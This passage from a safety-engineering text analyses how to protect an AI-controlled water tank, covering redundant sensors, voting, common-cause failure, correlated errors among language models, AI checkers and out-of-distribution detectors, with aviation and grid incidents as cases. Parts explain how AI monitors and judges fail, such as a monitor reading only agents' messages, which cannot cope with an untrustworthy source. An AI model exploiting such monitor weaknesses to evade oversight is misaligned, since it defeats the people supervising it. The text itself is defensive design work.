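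A maintenance AI could also raise the PFD. If it recommended testing the float switch only every five years because the switch had passed every test, the PFD would rise to about 0.044. Even with a demand only once in 50 years, the tank would overflow about once in 1,100 years instead of once in 5,700.

Owners can check their estimate of the demand rate by recording every demand, and HSE expects protection systems to indicate each one. If the true rate were once in 50 years, the chance of a demand in the first year would be about 2 percent. Two trips in that year would be a strong reason to recalculate, even though the protection system worked both times.

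Multiplying the demand rate by the PFD works only when demands are rare compared with tests. If the AI causes a demand every month and technicians still test the trip once a year, the formula predicts an overflow every 9.5 years. The real figure is about once in 60 years, because the trip breaks only about once in 57 years and each breakage leads to at most one overflow before somebody repairs it. Yearly testing hardly helps any more, because the next demand usually arrives long before the next test.

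For frequent demands, engineers therefore use the last column of the SIL table. The tank trip's failure rate of 2 × 10⁻⁶ per hour puts it in SIL 1, although it was in SIL 2 when demands were rare. HSE's rule of thumb for rarely used systems sets the test interval at about a tenth of the time between demands. Under that rule, an AI that causes a demand every 5 years would require a test every six months, which would halve the PFD and reduce overflows to about one every 1,100 years.

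### How much credit the ordinary controls get

Plants usually have several layers of protection. Besides the controls and the trip, the tank might have an alarm that alerts an operator and a wall that contains spilled water. Engineers estimate the overall risk by multiplying the demand rate by each layer's probability of failure. They typically assume that an operator stops the pump in nine out of ten cases. With that layer added, the tank with a demand every 5 years would again overflow about once in 5,700 years. The multiplication is valid only if the layers fail independently.

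IEC 61511 lets an owner count the ordinary control system as a protection layer, but only for reducing risk by a factor of less than 10. To claim more, the owner has to build it to the safety standard. One reason for the limit is that part of the control system may have caused the dangerous situation.

The British fuel-storage guidance adds that if a control system failure causes the demand, the control system may count as a protective layer only once, and only if the failed function and the protective one are sufficiently independent, with separate sensors and final elements. If something else causes the demand, the control system may count at most twice. The *Functional Safety Podcast*, from the safety consultancy Kenexis, describes a two-item limit in the standard itself.

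These rules greatly reduce what an owner can claim for the guards in the last two sections. Suppose the tank's filter and backup controller both run on the ordinary control computer. When the AI causes the trouble, the owner can count only one of them, and can claim that it reduces risk by a factor of less than 10. If that guard uses the AI's level sensor, the owner may not be able to count it at all. A proof that the filter never permits an unsafe inflow does not change this, because the proof holds only if the sensor and computer work.

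The guards are still useful because they can reduce the number of demands that the owner observes. But HSE expects even a safety function that reduces risk by a factor of ten or less to have competent staff, a clear specification, regular tests and control over changes. A waterworks that let its AI supplier update the filter remotely without review would not meet that standard.

### When stopping does harm

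An unnecessary trip can be dangerous. If the float switch fails and stops the pump at a water level of 3.0 m while firefighters are drawing 0.18 m³/s, the tank will be empty in less than six minutes. IEC 61511 therefore requires the specification to include a limit on the number of unnecessary trips.

A correct trip can also create a different hazard. In an example in the British guidance, a vessel separates gas from liquid. If the liquid level falls too low, a trip closes the liquid outlet so that gas can't escape through it. But liquid continues to enter, so the closed outlet can cause the level to rise until liquid flows into the gas pipe.

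On 28 April 2025, trips that protected individual power plants helped bring down the electricity grids of Spain and Portugal. More than 50 million people lost power, some for as long as 16 hours, according to Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout*. The *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026) from ENTSO-E, the association of European transmission grid operators, lists several interacting causes, none of which involved AI.

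The trouble began with reactive power, the part of alternating-current power that flows back and forth without doing useful work. Equipment that absorbs it lowers the local voltage. Many Spanish renewable plants absorbed it in a fixed proportion to their output, whatever the voltage, so when they generated less, they absorbed less and the voltage rose. Overvoltage relays then disconnected plants to protect them, which reduced absorption further and raised the voltage at the plants still connected.

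| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 12:32:00 to 12:32:48 | Large renewable plants reduced output by about 500 MW |
| 12:32:57 | A trip near Granada disconnected 355 MW |
| 12:33:16 | Trips near Badajoz disconnected 727 MW |
| 12:33:17 | Trips in five provinces disconnected 928 MW |
| 12:33:19 | Spain and Portugal began to lose synchronism with the rest of Europe |
| 12:33:21 | The alternating-current lines to France and Morocco were all disconnected |

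Albustami and Taha (2025), in *The Iberian Blackout*, estimate that the first reduction changed reactive power by about 100 megavolt-amperes reactive (MVAr). The Granada plants were absorbing another 165 MVAr when they tripped. The voltage on the 400 kV grid there was 417.9 kV, below the normal European maximum of 420 kV. Overvoltage relays often measure the voltage on the plant's side of a transformer, where it can be too high even when the grid's voltage is acceptable.

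Power Magazine reports that the panel found some plants with relays set to trip at lower voltages than the rules allowed, and others whose relays disconnected them instantly instead of waiting for a brief spike to pass. Even correct settings would have left little margin, because Spanish rules let the grid reach 435 kV at times and required generators to stay connected only up to 435 or 440 kV, depending on their age. The panel's simulations showed that more reserves of reactive power could have prevented the cascade, so the trips were only part of the cause.

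The grid's last automatic defence could not stop the collapse either. It disconnected customers as designed, but it was meant for a shortage of generation, which makes the frequency fall. Disconnecting customers can push the voltage higher. Albustami and Taha note that the panel found manual voltage control too slow for the final 38 seconds.

A PFD calculation would count a relay as successful if it disconnected its plant at the set voltage. A low PFD shows that a trip is likely to act, but the designer still has to show that acting is safe for everything connected to the plant. For process plants, the text that the Bureau of Indian Standards adopted requires designers to identify states that are safe individually but hazardous together, such as many vessels venting into the same flare at once. Likewise, a solar farm is safe when disconnected, but a grid will fail if too many farms disconnect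 at once.

Raising the trip voltage or adding a delay would keep more plants connected, but would expose their equipment to high voltage for longer. Red Eléctrica (2025), the Spanish grid operator, recommended reviewing the settings to prevent "incorrect disconnections". The European panel also wants operators to investigate unexpected trips that occur during normal operation, to find bad settings before a crisis.

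Albustami and Taha propose calculating in advance which relays would trip after a given event. In simulations that included a 2,000-node grid, their method flagged every event that caused further trips before the relays' time window closed. Grid operators could use such a check before giving an AI control of many solar farms, because the AI might keep each farm within its own limits and still reduce their output together, requiring hundreds of relays to respond at the same moment.

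## Redundant sensors and channels, and why they fail together

The tank's trip has one float switch, one relay and one contactor, and it fails about once in every 114 demands. If that is too often, the waterworks can install more of each. A channel is a complete path from a sensor to a final element. A plant with several channels needs a rule for combining them.

### Voting between channels

In a one-out-of-two arrangement, either channel can stop the pump alone, so the protection still works if one float switch jams. But either switch can also stop the pump by mistake, so false trips are twice as common as with a single channel. A two-out-of-two arrangement stops the pump only when both channels agree. This prevents most false trips, but a jammed switch in either channel disables the protection. A two-out-of-three arrangement stops the pump when any two channels agree, so it tolerates either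 one jammed switch or one false signal.

The formulas follow from the one for a single channel. The probability that a channel with failure rate λ has failed by time *t* after its last test is about λ*t*. The probability that both channels of a one-out-of-two pair have failed is (λ*t*)², which averages (λ*T*)²/3 over a test interval *T*. In a two-out-of-three arrangement, the failure of any of the three pairs defeats the trip, so the average is three times as high, or (λ*T*)². The table uses the trip's failure rate of 2 × 10⁻⁶ per hour and yearly tests.

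| Arrangement | Error it tolerates | PFD if channels fail independently |
|---|---|---|
| One channel | None | 0.0088 |
| One-out-of-two | One channel fails to act | 0.0001 |
| Two-out-of-two | One channel trips falsely | 0.0175 |
| Two-out-of-three | One channel fails in either way | 0.0003 |

Suppose each channel trips falsely once in 20 years. With one-out-of-two voting, the pump stops needlessly once in 10 years. With two-out-of-three voting, one false signal doesn't stop the pump, and technicians can repair the channel before another trips falsely. If each repair takes a week, the pump stops needlessly about once in 3,500 years.

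These figures apply only to complete channels. The relay and contactor together contribute 1.3 × 10⁻⁶ to the failure rate. If the waterworks installs three float switches but keeps a single relay and contactor, the PFD falls only to about 0.0057.

### Combining readings

The filter and the backup controller need a numeric water level rather than a yes-or-no signal. With three gauges, they can use the median, or middle reading. Suppose two gauges read 4.58 m and 4.60 m, and a third has stuck at 3.0 m. The 5 percent rule allows an inflow of 0.094 m³/s at the average level of 4.06 m, but only 0.042 m³/s at the median of 4.58 m. The median can't fall outside the range of the two good readings, however wrong the third is. But if two gauges stick at 3.0 m, the median is also 3.0 m.

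Two gauges can reveal a fault but usually can't show which is wrong. Satcom Guru's *737 aoa and redundancy* (2019), by the avionics engineer Peter Lemme, explains that designers can then switch off the function that uses the readings, or add a third source to break the tie. The tank's designer can also assume the worse reading. The filter would use the higher level to prevent an overflow, and the backup would use the lower one to keep the tank from running dry. If the readings are far apart, these rules can conflict, and the safest course is to call an operator.

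Lemme thinks designers should first get better at recognising a bad sensor without comparing it with another. For example, a reading that jumps faster than the aircraft could move must be wrong. He argues that adding a third sensor without such checks may make a system more complex and less available. The same check works for the tank, where the water can't rise faster than 1 cm per second with the pump at full flow, so a gauge that jumps 50 cm in a second has failed.

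### Measuring in different ways

Three identical gauges share a design, so the same dirt, cold or software error may affect them all. Engineers therefore often combine instruments that work on different principles. For example, a float switch moves with the water, while a radar level gauge sends microwaves down from the roof and times the echo. Debris might jam the float and condensation on the antenna might disturb the radar, but neither would affect both. The two instruments can still fail together through shared power, cabling or maintenance.

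Software can also estimate the level from other readings, such as metered inflow and outflow. The level should rise at a rate equal to the inflow minus the outflow, divided by the tank's area. With full inflow and a closed outlet, it should rise 30 cm in 30 seconds, so a gauge that stays at 3.0 m throughout has stuck.

Measuring the flow into and out of a tank helps with the problem described in Wan and colleagues' second theorem, that a filter can't distinguish a steady water level from a stuck sensor. When the level is steady, the two flows match. If the meters show 0.05 m³/s more entering than leaving, the water is rising 15 cm a minute, whatever the gauge shows.

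The estimate is reliable only for a short time because its errors accumulate. If the meters are wrong by a combined 0.002 m³/s, the estimate drifts 6 mm in a minute and 36 cm in an hour. It is a good check on a gauge that has just stopped moving, but it can't replace the gauge overnight. It also depends on the flow meters, so a power failure that disables both the gauge and the meters removes the estimate too.

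### Two frozen sensors over the Mediterranean

On 27 November 2008, an Airbus A320 that XL Airways Germany was about to return to its owner crashed off Perpignan in France, killing all seven people on board. The aircraft had three angle-of-attack sensors, whereas MCAS relied on one. David and Sartorius (2011), who worked on the investigation at the BEA, the French accident investigation agency, describe it in *Hands across the sea*. Three days before the flight, workers had rinsed dust off the fuselage without protecting the sensors. Water got into at least two of them and froze at cruising altitude.

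The vanes of sensors 1 and 2 froze at 4.2 and 3.7 degrees, according to the Flight Safety Foundation's account of the BEA's final report. Both angles are normal in cruise, so nothing seemed wrong. The third sensor still worked, but the two frozen ones gave similar readings. Lemme cites the accident as a case of two bad sensors outvoting a good one.

Later in the flight, the crew decided to test the automatic protections that keep an A320 from stalling. Airbus's manual requires a height of at least 10,000 feet for this test, but they began at about 4,000 feet. The captain slowed the aircraft and waited for the protections to act, but they didn't, because the frozen sensors still indicated a small angle. At 99 knots, the third sensor triggered the stall warning. The captain added thrust, but the automatic trim had already moved the horizontal tail to its full nose-up position, and he could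 not push the nose down far enough. The recording ended 62 seconds after the warning.

The frozen sensors were only one of several causes. David and Sartorius also list the crew's lack of training for such flights and the lack of rules governing those flights. If the crew had not relied on the protections, they would probably have landed safely with two frozen sensors.

The same kind of fault can also make a protection act when it shouldn't. On 5 November 2014, two of the three sensors on an Airbus A321 froze during a climb from Bilbao in Spain with 109 people on board. BFU's *Interim Report* (2015), from the German accident investigators, explains that the flight computers compared each sensor with the average of all three and rejected any that deviated too far. As long as sensors 1 and 2 both passed, the computers used only those two.

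The frozen sensors indicated about 4.5 degrees. As the aircraft accelerated, the protection's trigger angle fell to 4.2 degrees, so the protection pushed the nose down even though the wing was far from stalling. The aircraft descended at up to 4,000 feet per minute before the commander pulled back hard on the control stick and regained level flight. About a minute after the dive began, the computers rejected the third sensor, the only correct one.

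The crew then asked technicians on the ground for help. A fault message pointed to sensor 3, and the technicians suggested switching off its data unit if necessary. The crew switched it off, but this changed nothing, so they switched it on again. After studying the readings, the technicians realised that sensors 1 and 2 might have frozen. The crew switched off unit 2, which disabled the protection, and could release the stick 55 minutes after the dive began. The aircraft landed safely.

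Airbus first gave pilots a procedure for switching off two of the three units. A later airworthiness rule on the US Department of Transportation's website requires software that better detects blocked sensors, even when several are blocked at once.

The tank could fail in the same way in a cold winter. If two of its three gauges freeze at 3.0 m, two-out-of-three voting keeps the pump running while the third gauge shows the water rising to the rim. A rule that let any single gauge stop the pump would prevent the overflow, but it would also cause more false trips.

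### False spikes on Qantas flight 72

On 7 October 2008, Qantas flight 72, an Airbus A330, was cruising at 37,000 feet off Western Australia when one of its three air data units began sending false values. *In-flight upset* (2011), by the Australian Transport Safety Bureau (ATSB), describes brief spikes in every measurement from that unit. One of the first spikes gave an angle of attack of 50.6 degrees. The other two units worked normally throughout.

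The flight computers checked the three angles against one another. When all three agreed, they used the average of units 1 and 2. If either of those deviated significantly, the computers ignored the new readings and used a remembered value for 1.2 seconds. This worked for a single spike, but a second spike 1.2 seconds after the first, just as the remembered value expired, could get through.

Two minutes after the spikes began, the computers reacted to one and pushed the nose down. The command lasted less than two seconds, but it threw almost everybody who wasn't wearing a seat belt against the ceiling. It injured at least 110 of the 303 passengers and nine of the 12 crew, and 12 people had serious injuries. A milder dive followed less than three minutes later.

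The faulty unit probably labelled one measurement as another, so altitude, for instance, might have arrived marked as an angle. It sent the false values as valid data, and none of its built-in tests checked for this kind of error. The ATSB could not determine what triggered the fault. Investigators knew of only three such failures in more than 128 million hours of operation.

Unlike on the A320 at Perpignan, two of the three angle readings on this aircraft were correct. Their median would have stayed between the two correct values whatever the faulty unit sent. The weakness was in the rule that every channel used to combine the readings. Airbus reviewed, tested and simulated the system in the early 1990s without finding this flaw, which caused no other dive over 28 million flight hours. Airbus has since redesigned the rule.

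The waterworks should therefore examine its voting software as carefully as its gauges. Suppose the software responds to an implausible reading by using the last good one for 30 seconds, during which the water could rise 30 cm. If each new implausible reading restarts the 30 seconds, the software could keep using the old reading until the tank overflows.

### The beta factor

Engineers usually allow for shared causes with the beta-factor model. A fraction β of each channel's failures comes from causes that disable all the channels at once, and the rest affect one channel at a time. For two-out-of-three voting, this gives

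PFD ≈ ((1 − β)λ*T*)² + βλ*T*/2

The first term covers independent failures. The second applies the single-channel formula to the shared causes, because extra channels don't help against them. With the tank's figures and a β of 5 percent, the independent term is about 2.8 × 10⁻⁴ and the shared term about 4.4 × 10⁻⁴. Shared causes account for about 60 percent of the trip's PFD, even though they account for only 5 percent of a channel's failures.

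The total, 7.2 × 10⁻⁴, is still about 12 times lower than for a single channel. If the AI causes a demand every 5 years, the tank should overflow about once in 7,000 years instead of once in 570. The next table shows the effect of changing one thing at a time.

| Two-out-of-three trip with | Independent term | Shared term |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly tests, β = 5% | 2.8 × 10⁻⁴ | 4.4 × 10⁻⁴ |
| A fourth channel, any two of which can trip | 0.05 × 10⁻⁴ | 4.4 × 10⁻⁴ |
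| Tests every six months | 0.7 × 10⁻⁴ | 2.2 × 10⁻⁴ |
| β = 1% | 3.0 × 10⁻⁴ | 0.9 × 10⁻⁴ |
| β = 10% | 2.5 × 10⁻⁴ | 8.8 × 10⁻⁴ |

The fourth channel almost eliminates independent failures but does not reduce shared ones. Adding more identical channels would never bring the PFD below 4.4 × 10⁻⁴. If β is 10 percent instead of 5, the total PFD rises above 0.001 and the trip drops from the SIL 3 range to SIL 2, even though every part is as reliable as before.

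Staggering the tests also helps. If technicians test a different channel every four months instead of all three on the same day, each channel still gets a yearly test, but a fault that has disabled all three stays hidden for at most four months. The shared term falls to about 1.5 × 10⁻⁴ if a technician who finds one dead channel immediately checks the other two.

β is often the least certain number in the calculation. Failures that disable several channels together are rare, so a plant seldom has enough of them to estimate β, and engineers generally choose it by judging how separate and how different the channels are. The right value for the sensors on the A320 depended on how a painting contractor's staff would wash the fuselage.

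The model also uses a constant rate for shared failures, as it does for independent ones. That is reasonable for a power supply that may fail on any day, but not for a design error that causes failures only in a particular situation. For two copies of the AI that had never encountered a closed outlet, β is effectively 100 percent.

### Twenty-seven programs

Identical copies of a program share its errors, so an obvious solution is to have different people write different programs. Some railways and aircraft makers did this in the 1980s. Swedish State Railways used two programs to control signals around Gothenburg, and the lights turned red if the programs disagreed. The calculated benefit depended on the assumption that programmers working separately would make unrelated mistakes.

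In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, Knight and Leveson tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Students at two American universities wrote 27 programs from one specification for a simplified missile defence system, which decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor. The students were not allowed to discuss the project with one another. Each program had to pass 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million more tests and compared their outputs with those of a thoroughly tested reference program.

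Six of the programs never failed, and 23 were right more than 99.9 percent of the time. But two or more programs failed together in 1,255 of the tests, and the published statistics imply that independent failures would have produced only about 126 such cases. In two tests, eight programs failed at once. Programs from different universities failed together, so the shared failures did not come from one lecturer's teaching.

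Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong answers in borderline cases when a computer rounds its numbers. Others forgot one of the possible orders of three points when checking whether they lay on a straight line. Knight and Leveson blamed these errors on gaps in the students' understanding of numerical methods and geometry, not on the specification. They cautioned that the result applied to one fairly small problem, and that it showed multiple versions to be less reliable than theory predicted, not useless.

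Dave Eckhardt and Larry Lee had worked out why separate teams might fail together. Some inputs are hard for everyone. Let θ be the chance that a newly written program fails on a particular input. The chance that two programs both fail on an input picked at random is then

average of θ² = (average of θ)² + variance of θ

Multiplying the two failure rates gives only the first term. The variance is zero if every input is equally hard, and positive otherwise. Suppose programs never fail on 99 percent of inputs but fail 10 percent of the time on the rest. The average failure rate is 0.001, so multiplication predicts a double failure once in a million inputs. The actual rate is 0.01 × 0.1², or once in 10,000 inputs. This can happen even if the programmers never copied from each other or shared a textbook.

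In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI systems that write software. They combined 23 language models with three programming languages, and 48 of the resulting 69 programs passed the 200 entry tests. In a million further tests, two or more programs failed together 429 times, compared with about 115 expected if failures were independent. Groups of shared failures included programs from different AI systems and in different programming languages. The researchers traced most of the errors to weak points in the specification, so a clearer specification might have helped more than a greater variety of models.

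Voting still reduced failures when Ron and colleagues tried every possible group of three programs. A single program failed an average of 387 times in a million, while a majority vote of three failed 131 times. About two thirds of the groups never failed. Three AI-written versions of the tank's filter could be worth having, since they are now cheap to produce, but the waterworks should not estimate their combined failure rate by multiplying their individual rates.

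### One AI checking another

Language models also share errors when they answer questions directly. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined the answers of more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent if they had guessed randomly among the wrong answers. On another set, the figures were 42 percent and 13 percent.

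Models from the same company or with the same basic design shared more errors, but so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. Two models with no publicly known connection gave the same answer on 99.87 percent of the questions that both got wrong. Buying the two best models from competing suppliers therefore does not guarantee that they will make different mistakes.

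A more recent test suggests that the problem persists. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models which got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87 percent of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 percent of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5 percent. At least one of the 15 answered correctly on 98.4 percent. The vote did worse partly because it counted weak and strong models equally. But if 15 models were each right only 75 percent of the time and their errors were independent, a majority vote would be right about 98 percent of the time.

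These tests concern exam questions and law, so their percentages don't apply to an AI that controls pumps. Such AIs will probably still share errors, because similar training data will tend to omit the same situations. *The Honest Quorum Problem* (2026), which studies groups of AI agents that run computer infrastructure by voting, recommends measuring how often the voters share an error instead of counting the different models or suppliers.

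Suppose the tank's AI controller sends one unsafe command in every 1,000, and the waterworks adds a second AI to check its commands. In a trial with invented unsafe commands, the checker misses 1 percent. If it missed real ones at the same rate, one command in 100,000 would be both unsafe and approved. But the controller makes its real mistakes in unusual situations, such as a closed outlet, where the checker may also perform poorly. If the checker misses half of those mistakes, one command in 2,000 is both unsafe and approved, which is 50 times as many. The waterworks should therefore test the checker on mistakes that the controller has actually made.

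An AI that grades another AI's test results can also share its errors. Kim and colleagues found that a model acting as judge overstated the accuracy of models weaker than itself, because it marked a wrong answer as correct whenever it would have made the same error. The overstatement was largest for models from the judge's own company. An operator who relied on such a judge would underestimate the controller's error rate, and so how often the trip would be needed.

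Even completely different models fail together if they rely on the same bad data. *The Illusion of Independent Quorums* (2026) makes this argument about shared measurements and software tools. If the level gauge sticks at 3.0 m, every AI that reads it may reasonably approve full inflow. An AI checker is most useful when it has information that the controller lacks, such as flow meter readings or the crew's schedule for closing valves.

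For the tank, a few lines of ordinary code that compare the flows with the level are a better check than a second AI, because the code's errors are unlikely to coincide with gaps in the controller's training. The Canadian, UK and US nuclear regulators (CNSC, ONR and NRC) expect the traditional principles of diversity, redundancy and separation to remain valid for AI in nuclear plants. They also warn of common-cause failure when several reactor sites use the same AI system. The forty tanks face the same risk because they all run one model.

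### How many sensors have to be right

Voting among identical gauges is a special case of a more general question: how many readings can be wrong before a monitor no longer knows whether the plant is safe? Al-Eryani answered it in October 2026 for the decision module that switches from an AI to its backup. Suppose up to *q* readings may be wrong at once, in any combination and by any amount. If there is no measurement noise, the module can keep the plant safe exactly when the following condition holds:

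after removing any 2*q* readings, the rest still determine the safety-relevant quantity

The number is 2*q* rather than *q* because the module cannot identify which readings are wrong. Suppose the tank's two gauges show 3.0 m and 4.9 m, and either may be faulty. Both levels are consistent with a single fault, and removing two gauges leaves none to check them against. With three gauges, one is left. The tank therefore needs three gauges to tolerate one faulty gauge, and five to tolerate two.

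Two of the three sensors on the A320 at Perpignan gave wrong readings, so no voting rule could have reliably identified the true angle from the three values alone. Designers can do better if they know something about how sensors fail. For example, vanes that haven't moved for half an hour while the aircraft climbs, turns and slows down have probably frozen, and the improved Airbus software checks for blockages.

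The condition is easier to meet because the module only has to reconstruct the quantity that matters for safety, not the whole state of the plant. In Al-Eryani's model of a mobile phone network, a module that had to reconstruct the whole state could tolerate one wrong reading. A module that only had to detect an outage in any one cell could tolerate two, and one that only had to track the total load could tolerate three.

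Where engineers put trustworthy sensors, those that neither the AI nor anyone outside can influence, matters even more. If the readings from these sensors are enough to determine the safety-relevant quantity, the system can tolerate errors in all the other readings at once. In Al-Eryani's network, protecting three counters in this way raised the number of tolerable wrong readings from two to six. The benefit jumps once the protected readings are sufficient, so protecting fewer sensors may achieve much less.

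Suppose the waterworks has four level gauges on a network that the AI can also write to, and the budget for one more instrument. A fifth gauge on the same network would raise the number of tolerable wrong readings from one to two. A gauge wired directly to the decision module would raise it to four, because that gauge alone is enough to determine the level. A flow meter wired the same way would not do this, because it measures how fast water is entering the tank but not how much was there to begin with.

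A protected gauge can still freeze or break. The proof assumes that all readings in the protected group are correct, so the waterworks also needs enough protected gauges, preferably of different kinds, to tolerate ordinary faults. Real readings also contain noise, which weakens the guarantee. The calculated number of tolerable errors can also be sensitive to small errors in the calculation's inputs. When Al-Eryani estimated the network's behaviour from recorded data, errors of a fraction of a percent changed the number by a factor of three. An owner who quotes such a number should therefore state how large a margin it includes.

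If a plant doesn't meet the condition, the decision module can consider every state the readings allow and switch to the backup if any of them is unsafe. With one gauge at 3.0 m and the other at 4.9 m, it would close the tank's valve. This keeps the tank from overflowing but interrupts the supply each time a gauge fails.

The result also applies to a monitor that reads only the messages AI agents send. Al-Eryani shows that such a monitor can't tolerate even one untrustworthy source, however good it is at catching honest mistakes, because it has no reading from outside the agents' influence. A second AI that checks the tank's controller by reading only the controller's explanations has this weakness. To know whether the tank is about to overflow, the second AI needs a measurement of the water level that the controller can't alter.

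## Detecting when the AI is outside its competence

A reliable level reading shows how close the tank is to overflowing, but not whether the AI can handle the current situation. If a crew shuts the outlet while the water is at 3.0 m, the tank is far from its limit, but the AI is already in conditions that its training data never included. A level of 4.4 m while customers draw water steadily would be closer to the limit but familiar to the AI.

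Engineers call an input unlike the training data "out-of-distribution". A detector for such inputs that flagged the shut outlet at once could hand the tank to the backup controller 200 seconds before an overflow. The backup's own level trigger, at 4.65 m, would act 165 seconds later. The extra time is valuable, but these detectors are much less dependable than a level trigger.

### What the detectors compute

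The simplest check compares each input with a declared operating domain, the range of conditions the developer designed and tested the AI for. For the tank, this might be levels from 2.0 to 4.5 m and outflows from 0.03 to 0.18 m³/s. A shut outlet fails the check immediately because the outflow is zero. But some domains are hard to write down. Adelard's *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026), which the safety consultancy wrote for Britain's nuclear regulator, gives the example of a vision system that works only in certain lighting. Deciding whether an image meets that condition is much harder than checking a number against a range.

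A list of ranges also misses odd combinations of ordinary values. Distance measures can catch these. Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew (2026), in *OOD-RL-Bench*, include the Mahalanobis distance among the detectors they compare. It uses the mean μ of the training data and their covariance Σ, which records how much each variable varies and which ones vary together. Leaving out a small correction for numerical stability, the score for an input *x* is

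*z* = (*x* − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (*x* − μ)

Suppose the tank's inflow and outflow both averaged 0.10 m³/s in the training data, with a standard deviation of 0.03 and a correlation of 0.95. If both are now 0.13, the score is about 1. If the inflow is 0.13 and the outflow 0.07, the score is 40, although neither value is unusual by itself.

An ensemble is a group of models that learned from different samples of the same data. Their outputs tend to agree where the data were plentiful and diverge where they were sparse, so high variance among the outputs can serve as a warning. Five models might recommend inflows between 0.11 and 0.13 m³/s on an ordinary morning, but between 0 and 0.20 m³/s when the outlet is shut. The models can still agree on a wrong answer, because they share the gaps in their data.

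Conformal prediction, the method used earlier to set the AI's recovery deadline, can also use past forecast errors to put a margin around a level forecast. While conditions stay similar, a new reading has at least a 95 percent chance of falling within that margin, so one miss in 20 readings is normal. If misses were independent, five or more in 20 readings would occur by chance only about 0.3 percent of the time. That many misses therefore suggest that conditions have already changed and the 95 percent guarantee no longer holds.

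Another approach compares the plant with a physical model or a digital twin, a simulation that runs alongside the plant and receives the same commands. If the tank's level rises 1 mm per second faster than the metered flows can explain, water is coming in from somewhere else. This comparison can reveal a leak or a bad sensor, but not a gap in the AI's training. It would miss the shut outlet, for example, because with the outflow meter at zero, the twin correctly predicts that the water will rise.

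Slow changes, or drift, may never produce a single suspicious reading. Adelard lists gradual sensor degradation as one cause. A cumulative sum adds up small excesses until they become noticeable:

*g*ₜ = max(0, *g*ₜ₋₁ + *e*ₜ − ν − *k*)

Here *e*ₜ is the latest forecast error, ν is its normal average and *k* is an allowance for noise. Suppose the tank's forecast errors normally average 0.5 cm, *k* is 0.2 cm, and pump wear raises the errors to 1.0 cm. Each reading then adds 0.3 cm to the sum, which reaches an alarm level of 3 cm after ten readings.

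### Results in simulation

In *Risk and Anomaly Identification for Distribution Network Optimal Operation*, Zhang (2026) tested detectors of unfamiliar conditions on a learned controller for a simulated local power network with 907 nodes. These conditions included surges in demand, sudden losses of solar power and falsified sensor readings. When set to catch 95 percent of abnormal days, an ensemble of 11 models falsely flagged 5.8 percent of normal days. Measuring the distance to the nearest training examples worked almost as well, falsely flagging just under 6 percent.

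Demand at the waterworks on New Year's Eve might be unlike anything in the training data and still cause no trouble. The ensemble was better than the distance and density detectors at showing which unfamiliar days were harmful. Its score had a rank correlation of 0.61 with the controller's loss of performance, where 1 would be a perfect match. For the other two detectors, the correlation was slightly negative.

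Zhang then used the ensemble's score to decide when to hand control to a conventional optimiser. With a threshold meant to catch 90 percent of harmful conditions, the optimiser took over in 75.8 percent of test episodes and removed 94 percent of the excess penalty for breaking the network's limits in critical conditions. Lowering the target to 80 percent reduced takeovers to 61.5 percent of episodes, and the optimiser then removed 88 percent of the excess penalty. The network was safer largely because the optimiser was usually in control. Each newly trained ensemble also needed its own threshold, so a waterworks that retrained its models would have to recalibrate the detector.

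Mittag and colleagues tested eight detectors on nine kinds of fault in a simulated spacecraft landing. After each fault began, the detectors had 334 time steps to raise an alarm. The table gives averages over all nine faults for five of the detectors.

| Detector | Normal steps falsely flagged when it catches 95% of abnormal ones | Delay at its own alarm threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Learned model of the lander's motion | 38% | 272 steps |
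| Statistics over a moving window | 38% | 49 steps |
| Ensemble disagreement | 64% | 132 steps |
| Mahalanobis distance | 74% | 109 steps |
| Cumulative sum | 81% | 146 steps |

The learned model was the best at separating abnormal steps from normal ones, but also the slowest to raise an alarm. Its threshold was the highest score in the normal validation data, and most faults took a long time to push the score above it. The two numeric columns use different thresholds, so a buyer can't expect both figures at once.

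Performance also varied widely between faults, which the averages do not show. The moving-window detector caught random noise in the readings almost immediately, with no false alarms. When the fault changed only how the lander responded to its main engine, the learned model raised no alarm in any of the 20 test flights. The ninefold average is therefore a poor guide to how well a detector would catch the one fault that matters at a particular plant.

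Another detector, which looked for diverging trajectories, mostly distinguished late steps in a flight from early ones. It seemed excellent until the researchers compared normal and faulty flights at the same step. A waterworks could make the same mistake by testing a detector on normal data from the daytime and faults from the night.

### Why most alarms are false

A detector with a 1 percent false-alarm rate can produce more false alarms than real ones, because the AI makes many decisions and is rarely outside its competence. If the AI makes one decision a minute, or 525,600 a year, and the detector wrongly flags 1 percent of them, it produces 5,256 false alarms a year, or about 14 a day.

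Suppose there are five real excursions a year, each lasting for one decision, and the detector catches 99 percent of them. The share of alarms that are real is

5 × 0.99 / (5 × 0.99 + 5,256) ≈ 0.0009

About one alarm in a thousand is real. Raising the detection rate to 100 percent would hardly change this. For half the alarms to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 1 percent to about one in 100,000. The tank's AI issues a command every 10 seconds, so checking every command at the 1 percent rate would produce six times as many false alarms. Operators may start to ignore the alarms, which is a human supervision problem.

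### Persistence and graded responses

Real excursions usually last longer than one decision, so engineers can filter out false alarms with a persistence rule, which requires several abnormal results in a row. If false results are independent, the chance of three in a row is 0.01³, or one in a million, and the waterworks gets about one false alarm every two years. The chance that all three checks catch a real excursion is still 97 percent.

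False results are seldom independent, though. A storm that makes one reading look strange will probably affect the next one too. If each false result has a 50 percent chance of being followed by another, three in a row still occur about 1,300 times a year.

Waiting for a third abnormal result also delays the response. With one check a minute, the first abnormal result may come 60 seconds after the outlet shuts, and the third comes two minutes later. At full inflow, the water would have risen from 3.0 m to 4.80 m by then, and the backup's level trigger would already have acted. Raising the alarm threshold causes a similar delay. For one method of detecting attacks on industrial systems, *OT-DETECT* (2026) derives a limit on the average delay, and this limit grows roughly in proportion to the threshold.

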